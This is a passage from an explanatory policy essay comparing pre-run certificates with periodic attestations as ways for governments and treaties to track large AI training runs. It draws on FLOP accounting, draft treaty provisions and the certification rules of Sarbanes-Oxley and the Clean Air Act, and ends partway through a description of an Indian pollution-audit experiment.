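# Certifying AI training runs before launch or attesting to them afterwards

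## What does each certificate say, and when is it signed?

A government that wants to limit or monitor the training of powerful AI models has to know who is training them and on what scale, and it can require developers to report this in signed documents. A *pre-run certificate* is a signed statement of a training run's planned compute, purpose, place and dates, which the developer files before the run starts. A *periodic attestation* is a signed statement that the developer's training over a past quarter or year complied with the rules. An international agreement could require its member states to collect either document or both. No AI treaty in force does so, and the proposals come mainly from draft treaties, national laws and research on verification.

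A *training run* is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In pre-training, usually the largest part, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Belfield (2025) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most capable systems take months to train and occupy a large share of a company's computing power.

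### Counting a run in FLOP

Regulators measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps chips carry out. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP above which a duty to report, a need for approval or a ban applies. Compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but developers know the compute budget before training and often discover the abilities afterwards.

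The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give the basic formula:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they wait for memory and for each other. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of the AI model database run by the research group Epoch AI.

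A second method estimates the same total without a guess about utilisation. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which is used to correct the parameters, takes about four.

A developer can estimate a run's training compute before it starts, either from the model's size and data or from the chips it has set aside. It has already decided all of these, so only the utilisation is a forecast, which it can replace with measurements afterwards. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a record of chip-hours often exists outside the developer's own logs. The Commission gives an example of an estimate from chip-hours. It takes the 370,000 H100-hours that one developer published for a small language model, assumes 50 percent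 utilisation, and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, shows how much depends on that assumed percentage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states report runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision). The drafters calculate that 16 of these chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

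Sixteen chips at 989 trillion operations per second perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations each second, so 10^22 operations take some 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. This assumes the chips run at their full 16-bit speed, with no allowance for waiting. The drafters get the same effective speed by assuming 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, for which NVIDIA rates the H100 at twice its 16-bit speed. A developer training at 16 bits would need perfect utilisation to finish in a week. At 40 percent, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the same run takes about 18 days, and reaching 10^24 FLOP takes five years, not the two that the drafters give.

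Neither figure is a mistake. The draft counts operations in whichever format gives the higher total, so 8-bit operations count in full, and Scher and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic. The shorter time is the prudent one for a regulator who wants to know how soon unmonitored chips could cross a threshold. A FLOP figure or duration on a certificate is hard to interpret unless the certificate also states the number format and the utilisation.

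Two honest engineers could report quite different compute totals for the same model, depending on what they count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The Commission wants a cumulative figure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, even samples the developer later discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. A forecast is comparable with a later record only if both use the same counting rule.

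### One run, from plan to reporting date

Suppose a treaty sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP and requires companies to file four weeks before launch and attest within about a month of the end of each quarter. In January, a developer with 30,000 H100s decides to train a new language model. It sets aside 20,000 of the chips for 90 days and expects 40 percent utilisation, which comes to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model will have 500 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, close enough to suggest that neither estimate contains a large arithmetic error.

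| Date | Event | What the company signs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Managers allot the chips and engineers estimate the compute | Nothing |
| 1 February | The company files its plan | Pre-run certificate for 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 March | Training starts | Nothing |
| 30 April | The report for January to March falls due | Attestation that includes the run's first 31 days, 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 May | Managers extend the run by 30 days | Amended certificate for 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
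| 28 June | Training ends | Nothing, unless the rules call for a completion notice |
| 31 July | The report for April to June falls due | Attestation that includes the remaining 89 days, 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The extension in May raises the planned compute by a third. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and under a similar tolerance this change would be slightly too large to leave unreported. A plan can also start below the threshold and later exceed it, so the Commission expects developers to monitor their compute use during training and to notify it once they know they will exceed the threshold. A treaty would need a similar rule, since otherwise a developer could plan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, file nothing and train past the threshold.

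Over the run, the chips average 38 percent utilisation, and the two attestations add up to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly under the amended forecast. The company signs the April attestation while the run is still going, since an attestation covers a past period and not necessarily a finished run. If attestations were due annually, the company would sign only one, perhaps at the end of the following January, eleven months after launch.

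### A forecast and a record

| | Pre-run certificate | Periodic attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One run | All training in the period, at every site the company uses |
| Kind of statement | A forecast, and a promise to keep to it | A record of past facts |
| Compute | Planned chips, utilisation and total FLOP, with the method of estimation | Measured FLOP for each run, with the logs or bills behind it |
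| Purpose | The kind of model the company intends to train | What it trained, and any departure from the certificate |
| Place and dates | Planned | Actual |
| Other runs | No claim | A claim that there were none above the threshold |
| Innocent errors | Plans change, hardware fails | Gaps in the logs, double counting |

The certificate should state the training run's purpose because rules can treat equal amounts of compute differently. The Commission considers that a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose AI model, but that a language model trained with the same amount probably is. Scher and colleagues also allow for possible exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. However, the purpose is harder to verify than the compute figure, because nobody can measure an intention in advance, while an inspector can later look up the chips and dates from which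 the compute figure follows.

The biggest difference is in the row on other runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for a verifier: checking that declared workloads are what their owner claims, and checking that there were no undeclared ones. It divides the search for undeclared work into looking for hidden uses of declared computing clusters and looking for hidden clusters. A pre-run certificate bears on the accuracy of one declaration, while the attestation also contains a claim about all other runs.

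That claim covers a lot of computing, even at an honest company. From April to June, the hypothetical developer's 30,000 chips supplied 2.73 million chip-days, of which the certified run used 1.78 million. The remaining 950,000 probably went to serving customers and small experiments, but at 40 percent utilisation they would have been enough for a second run of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the reporting threshold. A *covert run* is a run above that threshold that its developer hides from the authority. The developer files no certificate for a covert run, so at first it has signed nothing false. At the next reporting date, its officer must either falsely deny in writing that the run took place, which some laws treat as a crime, or openly fail to attest.

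The authority can also check each document against other information. It can compile the certificates into a *run register*, a list of all certified runs, and if inspectors or a foreign intelligence service find a large run, the authority can check whether it is listed. It can use the attestations for *reconciliation*, which means comparing the compute a developer reports with the capacity its chips had over the same period.

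### Notification, authorization and attestation

A developer may file a certificate before a run either to notify an authority or to seek its authorization. *Notification* informs the authority, and the run may go ahead without its consent. *Authorization* is that consent, and the run may not start without it. The same certificate could serve for either, but if the authority doesn't respond, the developer may launch under a notification rule and must wait under an authorization rule.

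EU law sets a light notification requirement. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main pre-training run, but the two weeks start with the estimate, so a company that launches a few days later can notify on time after training has begun. To guarantee notice before launch, a treaty would have to tie the deadline to the launch itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this by requiring states to report runs "prior to initiation". It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each such run in writing.

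Belfield treats notice and consent as successive stages. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier runs, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need approval, as operators of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. A state can therefore adopt pre-run certificates without deciding whether it will ever refuse one.

An *attestation* covers past conduct, so an authority that receives one can investigate or punish but can no longer prevent the run. It can be used alongside either kind of advance filing. It differs from an inventory, such as the register of larger chip clusters that each state would update at least every 90 days under the MIRI draft. The register would list their location, type and number, but not what anyone trained on them.

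### Who signs, who receives, and why a treaty needs company filings

The *certifying officer*, a company executive who is personally answerable for the statement, signs both documents. Seniority matters more for the attestation, because the head of one project can vouch for that project's compute budget, but only someone with authority over all of the company's sites and cloud contracts can credibly state that no other large run took place. The company files with the *national authority*, the government body that answers for the state's compliance with the treaty. The authority then makes declarations to the *treaty body*, the international organisation that verifies them.

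Treaties bind states, but the chips and the plans are mostly in private hands. Scher and colleagues require each state to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which a government can do only if it learns of those runs in time. Belfield observes that, until recently, governments learned of new frontier models when a company announced them or voluntarily gave advance notice. Satellite images and power consumption can reveal a very large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. So a state that joins such a treaty needs a domestic law that requires companies to report their runs. The MIRI draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. After ratifying it, the United States passed an implementing act in 1998 and issued regulations to make American companies comply.

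The number of filings depends almost entirely on the threshold. Belfield expects frontier AI governance to concern five to ten large companies, each capable of one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean at most twenty certificates a year. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover many more developers, since more than 200 models had already passed it when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared.

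## How would certification before a run work?

Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty contains a detailed procedure for approving a training run before it starts. There are two versions. One was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The other, which is stricter, is in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues.

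Both versions require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24, or above 10^23 for post-training. A run at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the approval procedure covers only runs that are small by the standards of large developers. The hypothetical run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal. However, a treaty with higher thresholds could use the same procedure unchanged.

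### Filing and approval

| Step | Version published with the book | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Training code and a FLOP estimate, with supervised access to the data | Training code, training data and a FLOP estimate |
| Decision | The treaty body decides | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| No answer | The run may start after 30 days, unless the treaty body extends the review | The run may not start |
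| Methods | No list of permitted techniques | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Exemptions | The Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, grants them by a two-thirds vote | The treaty body grants them, and the United States or China can veto them |

In both versions the treaty body may ask for further documents, and it may refuse a run if its staff can't see enough of the data. Because the data may include trade secrets, health records or classified material, staff work under supervision and the facility logs their access. A run at the upper limit could train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, more than anyone could read in a month, so staff would have to rely on samples and automated searches. They would probably learn more from the code, which is much shorter, because it specifies the model's size and training method.

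Under the book's version, a developer that hears nothing for 30 days may start. The company that filed on 1 February for a launch on 1 March would have to wait until 3 March. This rule protects developers from an authority that neglects their filings, but it protects them less from one that wants to stall, because the treaty body can extend the review as often as it likes by giving notice, and the state's remedy is to appeal to the body's director or the Executive Council.

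The paper's Article IV sets no deadline, and either inspector can block a run or demand changes to it. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list, so they can reject even a small run if it uses a new method. The list fits MIRI's aim of halting progress in algorithms as well as in scale, whereas a treaty meant only to register large runs would have little use for it.

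The paper's version moves the decision from an international organisation to two governments. A company in India or France would need the consent of American and Chinese officials whose countries may have competing companies, and Article IV doesn't require them to give reasons for a refusal. American and Chinese developers have some protection, since each government needs the other's approval for its own companies' runs and could retaliate. Companies elsewhere have no such leverage. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they expect the parties to distrust each other, and they want both governments to be able to check compliance themselves.

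Hardware could eventually do part of the inspectors' job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out certain training runs only if an authority had cryptographically signed that run. The chips could require signatures from every government in a group, or from only a majority so that no single country could veto a run.

### During the run and after it

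During a run, the treaty body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs. These powers partly make up for how little a plan reveals, since approval rests on code, data and an estimate, while a checkpoint is a working model that evaluators can test. A developer that has to pause loses time but can later resume from the latest checkpoint.

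Both versions leave the details of monitoring to a future annex. Article IV gives no test for what counts as worrying. A pause lasts until the treaty body considers the run safe. If a state discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds, it must report and halt the run, which may resume only with the treaty body's approval.

Neither version requires a closing report. The treaty body can request the final model, but the developer doesn't have to state how much compute the run used or when it ended. A short report with both facts would be easy to add and would give each entry in the run register an end date. Without an end date on record, a developer could present later training as part of a run the authority has already approved.

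### What other proposals ask for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that contain concrete verification or enforcement measures. Four of them, including MIRI's, would require an authority's approval before training. The idea is therefore common among people who have worked out such agreements in detail, but the sample is small. Aaron Scher of MIRI also wrote or co-wrote three of the eight proposals, including two of the four that would require prior approval.

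Another of the four is *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. It would regulate runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27, both a thousand times MIRI's limits. Under ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an American developer seeking a training licence at the lower threshold would have to submit detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model for its intended use, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous. In a version for other governments, ControlAI ties these plans to the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Regulators could delete prohibited systems and withdraw the licences of developers that build them.

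Anthony Aguirre uses the same two thresholds in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay from the Future of Life Institute, but approval depends on what the model can do. He sorts models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would register with its national authority any model strong in two of these properties. If a model is strong in all three, the developer would submit a safety and security plan and wait for approval. Separately, American companies would register every run they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

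The last of the four, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about how a state could credibly demonstrate to others that it follows the rules. It includes licences for training a specific model in an appendix of further verification mechanisms. It concludes that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. Until then, they could use inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, as MIRI proposes.

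ControlAI and Aguirre would have the developer argue that it can control the risks. Belfield has the same idea, and compares this written argument to the safety cases that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. A developer would give evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, describe its information security, and explain how it will test the model. Independent assessors could comment on the case, and the run should go ahead only if regulators are convinced that the risks are low enough.

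MIRI's reviewers would instead check mainly whether a run is small and uses familiar methods. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no safety case for a very large run deserves approval, and it is more honest to set a numerical limit. But a fixed limit would block runs that a competent regulator could have allowed if convincing safety cases are possible. A limit is still far easier to apply consistently, because two inspectors are more likely to agree on a FLOP count than on the quality of an argument.

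### When does a run begin?

An authority can approve a run before it starts only if everyone agrees on what a run is and when it starts. *Article II* of the treaty published with the book defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and Scher and colleagues use the same words. The definition includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many variants of a model to find the best settings.

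Neither version defines when a run is initiated. The most natural choice is the first update to the parameters, which a developer's logs would normally record. But developers usually train smaller test models before the main one. If those tests amount to a large hyperparameter search, they count as a separate run, and the developer would have to file before it has the results that help it decide what to file.

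Restarts after a hardware failure are easier, because engineers reload the latest checkpoint and are clearly continuing the same run. But sometimes training goes wrong and they return to a much older checkpoint. If the hypothetical developer discarded ten days of work, it would lose 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11 percent of its compute budget. Those ten days would contribute nothing to the final model, but the chips were running throughout, so a certificate meant to match chip activity should include them.

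Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because both versions define post-training as a separate run that follows pre-training. A developer would file for post-training separately, even if the developer had planned both stages together and used the same chips. If a company feeds new data into its model every week, its runs have no obvious start date. Depending on how one reads the definition, either its pre-training never ends or it starts a new post-training run each week.

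Whether the authority counts compute per run or cumulatively matters because a developer can divide training into pieces. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold for MIRI's ban, and then adds ten rounds of reinforcement learning of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. If the authority counts per run, every run is within its limit, yet the finished model has received 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the ban's threshold. Under cumulative counting, the second round would take the model past that threshold.

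Scher and colleagues describe their limits as applying to total training FLOP, which suggests a cumulative count, but neither Article II nor Article IV contains a rule for adding up successive runs. Inspectors could still stop the sequence, because each round is large enough to need their approval. They would be less likely to stop a sequence of rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, which a developer may run without reporting.

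Aguirre's appendixes give a full rule for counting compute cumulatively. His "compute causal graph" includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. A fine-tuned model's total includes the total of the model it started from, plus the compute for the fine-tuning and for preparing its data. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, the total also includes the larger model's training. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that people have examined and discarded.

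This closes the loophole but also covers many minor projects. If someone trained a small model with 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of the hypothetical developer's model, its total would be above 6 × 10^25, and Aguirre's registration rule could apply to it. If the large model's weights were public, the same would be true of every hobbyist's fine-tune. These people may not know how much compute to add, since many developers don't publish their training compute. The human cut-off is also vague, because it's unclear whether an editor who picks the best of a model's answers has changed them significantly.

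Cumulative counting would cause problems for existing models too. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A strict cumulative ban would outlaw even the smallest further training of these models. The drafters therefore treat any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. The text doesn't make clear whether that limit applies to each new run or to all of a model's new runs combined.

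A treaty could combine the two counts by requiring a filing when a model's cumulative total is above the threshold and the training since its last filing exceeds some minimum. If the minimum were 10^22 FLOP, for example, the authority would see the rounds of reinforcement learning, including small ones once they added up to it, while most hobbyists would have nothing to file.

Another option is to approve training in instalments. *Chapter 8* of *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that perform only a licensed amount of training, after which the user needs new permission. At 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day, an instalment of 10^25 FLOP would last the hypothetical developer about two weeks. It would no longer matter when a run began, and a company that trained continuously would keep renewing its permission. But the chips would stop unless the authority answered each request quickly.

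Another option, described in an article in Lawfare, is a single licence that the developer would need before development begins and would have to maintain through training and deployment. Reinforcement learning would then fall under the original licence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) avoids the problem altogether by proposing to regulate large AI developers as companies, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI. That is simpler to define, but it doesn't by itself give an authority a list of runs to compare with one it detects.

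### Changing an approved plan

Engineers adjust a long run as they go, and an authority that had to approve every adjustment would end up making the project's routine decisions. Under both versions of Article IV, the treaty body approves a set of small modifications in advance. The developer can then make these without waiting, and the treaty body receives a report of each one. The text contains no examples, but the set might include restarts from a checkpoint, replacement chips of the same type, and changes to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A new source of data or an extra stage of reinforcement learning would be harder to classify as small.

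A larger compute budget is the clearest reason to file again, since the thresholds depend on it. Article IV doesn't specify what happens when a run exceeds its compute estimate but stays below the level at which runs are banned. If an extension needs the same review as a new run, the developer has to realize early that it will need an extension. The hypothetical company decided on 10 May to extend a run that was due to end on 29 May. With a 30-day review, it could not have continued the run before 9 June, and 20,000 chips would have been idle for more than a week.

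Developers would probably certify more compute than they expect to use, to protect themselves. This wouldn't harm them, but it would make the register less informative. If a company certifies 10^26 FLOP and its run uses 6 × 10^25, it has 4 × 10^25 left over, enough to make a second large run look like part of the first. A tolerance for small overruns would give developers less reason to certify too much, and a closing report would cancel any unused allowance. Chips of the kind Aguirre describes could enforce the budget directly by stopping at the certified total.

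### What does a declared purpose add?

A statement of purpose can describe the kind of model, such as a weather model or a language model, or the developer's intended use for it. Reviewers with the code and data can check the kind of model fairly easily, because nobody trains a weather model on trillions of words of text. They can't check the intended use, because the same language model can answer customers' questions, write software and help someone plan a cyberattack, and its developer can find new uses for it after training.

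Neither version of Article IV requires a filing to state the run's purpose, although the treaty body may ask for it. Purpose matters mainly for exemptions, such as the possible one for medical technology. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, or the treaty body may presume approval for it below that limit, so a developer has a reason to describe a general model as a medical one. A declaration of purpose is easy to fake, but it has some value because a company that certifies a medical model and trains a general one has signed a false statement that its own code would expose.

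ControlAI asks for the intended use before training but relies more on a second licence afterwards. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purposes and the economic sectors it will operate in. ControlAI is explicitly concerned that a developer could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. Declaring purposes at this stage makes sense because the model already exists, so a regulator can compare the declared use with what the model can do.

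Before training, nobody can make that comparison reliably. Companies use scaling laws, which relate the compute spent on pre-training to a model's average error in predicting text. But MIRI points out that this error means little until someone connects it to real-world abilities, such as doing AI research. A developer might forecast its model's error accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both have changed.

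This uncertainty is a problem for Aguirre's categories. A developer that expects its model to be strong in two of his three properties only has to register, but if the model turns out to be strong in all three, the developer should have obtained approval first. He classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which would have required nothing before training. But GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have had to be registered under his separate rule for large runs. In that case the compute threshold requires registration even though the category, which depends on a guess, does not.

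MIRI would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but a developer may discover them too late to contain a dangerous model. It supports compute thresholds as a usable substitute because outsiders can check compute by monitoring chips, and compute correlates reasonably well with ability. A company is also unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident, but could easily cross one based on ability. Aguirre calls compute a very imperfect proxy but also defends it because a regulator can measure it.

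This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must file. It is a weaker argument that runs below the threshold are safe, and MIRI calls its own limit a gamble. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute, and the effect of post-training is especially uncertain. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and believes the recent trend is faster. Even at that rate, abilities that required 10^24 FLOP would require only about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later. MIRI would restrict research on algorithms and allow only approved techniques, which should keep compute and ability more closely linked. A treaty that required certificates but didn't restrict research would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and each reduction would cover more developers.

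## How would periodic attestation of past training work?

An authority that relies on periodic attestation instead of prior approval depends heavily on the signed reports being true. California already collects periodic reports from large AI developers, and some federal bills would add audits. But two older American laws, one on company accounts and the other on air pollution, have more detailed rules about who signs, what the signer must know and how the government can punish a false statement.

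### Two American models

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 302 of the act, now the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances.

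The officers also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that bring important information to them. They must have evaluated these controls within the 90 days before the report and must tell the outside auditors about any serious weaknesses. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification and sets criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section's heading refers to a failure to certify, but its text sets penalties only for certifying falsely.

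Title V of the Clean Air Act requires large sources of air pollution to hold operating permits. Under the federal *Permit content* rule, a responsible official must certify compliance at least once a year. The certification must state, for each permit condition, how compliance was checked and whether it was continuous or intermittent. It must also identify every deviation.

The two laws differ in what they require the signer to find out. For Clean Air Act permits that the federal government administers itself, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit content* (2019) requires a statement "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". An AI executive who never asks what the company's other data centres are doing could truthfully claim to know of no other large run, although Sarbanes-Oxley would also require an assessment of whether the company's controls were adequate. Under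 the Clean Air Act's wording, the same executive would be falsely claiming to have made a reasonable inquiry.

Under an AI treaty, a company officer might state that, after reasonable inquiry, they know of no training run above the threshold by the company, its subsidiaries or anyone training on its behalf, other than those listed. The officer would also certify that the company has procedures for finding such runs.

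### From compute logs to a signature

The company first needs a log of every job on its chips during the period, including chips it rents. Title V requires operators to record the date, place and time of each measurement, who analysed it, by what method, and the operating conditions. The equivalent compute log would record the cluster, the start and end times, the number of chips, the number format and the measured utilisation. Title V also requires operators to keep their monitoring records for at least five years. With a similar rule for compute, an inspector who learned of a suspicious run three years later could still ask for the logs.

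From April to June, the hypothetical developer's chips supplied about 950,000 chip-days outside its certified run. Nobody could review every small job in that total, but the company could list every training job above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the reporting threshold, for the certifying officer to read. At 40 percent utilisation, a job of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, so the list would have at most 32 entries. Each entry should name the model the job started from, because several jobs on one model can add up to a large run.

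The officer has to rely on other people for most of this. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide to the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, advises signing officers to be able to explain why they believe each statement in a report. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, from GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes the rule that put section 302 into effect. The rule requires companies to maintain procedures for recording and summarising the required information, and to evaluate regularly whether those procedures work.

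An AI company could meet a similar requirement with a series of internal sign-offs. The manager of each data centre would sign for the use of its chips, and the head of each research team for its training jobs. The finance department would sign for all rented computing, because a team that hides a run on rented chips still generates an invoice. Someone outside these groups would then compare the total with the company's capacity before the officer signed. Whether outsiders can trust the logs is a separate technical problem.

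A month after the period ends is probably enough time for this work if the company keeps its logs up to date. Some errors will still get through. If the hypothetical developer's logs had missed 1,000 of the run's 20,000 chips, for example, its April figure would have been 5 percent too low. The company should be able to correct such an error without anyone being guilty of an offence, as long as it reports the error when it finds it. Title V similarly requires operators to report permit breaches promptly, along with the probable cause and any corrective action.

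Sarbanes-Oxley also gives executives a financial reason to prevent errors. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty accounts. The law's text doesn't require the misconduct to be their own. A comparable rule for compute reports would give executives a reason to look for covert runs, even if a prosecutor could never prove they knew of one.

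Sarbanes-Oxley relies on private auditors for an outside check and makes it unlawful for a company's officers to fraudulently mislead them. Title V gives government officials the right to enter a site, inspect its equipment and copy its records. An AI authority could use either approach, but private auditors need the right incentives, as an experiment in India showed.

### Quarterly or annual?

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model from 1 January to 31 March. If attestations are due a month after each quarter ends, then by 30 April its officer must either sign a false statement or refuse to sign. If they are due a month after each year ends, the officer has until the end of the following January, ten months after the run ended. The executive who ordered the run might have left by then, and a successor who knew nothing about it could sign in good faith.

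A quarterly attestation should cover each run's total compute to date, including compute from earlier quarters. Otherwise, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP that used 8 × 10^24 in each of two quarters would fall under the 10^25 threshold both times.

The drawback of quarterly attestation is the extra work. With the five to ten large companies that Belfield expects, an authority would receive 20 to 40 attestations a year instead of five to ten, and a thorough audit of each might take longer than a quarter. Under Title V, operators submit monitoring reports at least every six months and report deviations promptly, but need to certify compliance with the whole permit only once a year. An AI treaty could similarly require an officer of each company to sign compute totals and deny any other large runs every quarter, with a full outside audit once a year. This seems better than either cycle alone, because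 the officer has to answer the most important question soon after the training and the auditors still have time to check the details.

### Silence, a wrong forecast and a lie

If a rule requires only advance filings, a developer can hide a training run without lying, just by not filing. The authority may not notice, because it doesn't know a filing was due. With periodic attestation, the authority expects a document from every company on its list, so a missing one is obvious.

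| What happened | What the authority has on file | What a prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert run under a rule that only requires filing | Nothing | That someone knowingly failed to report it | Two years under the Clean Air Act; section 906 sets none |
| Certified run that exceeds its forecast | A forecast that proved wrong | That the signer disbelieved it when signing | Two years under the Clean Air Act if the signer did; none for an honest forecast |
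| Covert run followed by a false attestation | A signed denial | That the signer knew the denial was false | Two years under the Clean Air Act; 10 or 20 under section 906 |

Under the Clean Air Act, knowingly making a false certification and knowingly failing to report carry the same maximum sentence of two years, according to the U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement* section. Operating without a permit carries up to five years, according to the EPA's summary, *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act*. By analogy, launching a run without a required authorization could be a more serious crime than lying about it afterwards. The act also lets prosecutors charge a responsible corporate officer, so an individual can face charges even for a failure to file.

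So attestation brings a heavier penalty only if the legislature writes one into the law, as Congress did in section 906. But attestation does make a particular person decide whether to lie, and it gives prosecutors a signed document to use as evidence if that person does.

Signing a forecast carries less risk. The hypothetical developer's February certificate turned out to be wrong when managers extended the run in May, but it wasn't false when the officer signed it, because nobody had planned the extension yet. It would have been false if it had said 90 days when managers had already reserved the chips for 120.

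American law makes the same distinction elsewhere. The federal securities fraud statute covers false "promises" as well as false representations. In *Durland v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court held that promises about the future can amount to mail fraud if the person making them does not intend to keep them. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, it held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. An officer who certifies a compute budget without asking the engineers might therefore be in legal trouble even if the officer believed the figure.

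To prove that a forecast was dishonest, a prosecutor needs evidence of what the signer believed on that day, such as emails or chip reservations. For a false attestation, the prosecutor can use logs or bills to show that the run took place, but must still prove that the signer knew about it. A treaty could make proof of knowledge less important by adding civil penalties. The Clean Air Act's general civil provision, for example, doesn't require such proof, and the Act's text allows penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

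### Would the reports be true?

The clearest evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator and involved 473 industrial plants. Each plant had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure its emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors could lose the right to work if they filed false reports, but they could also lose clients by being strict.

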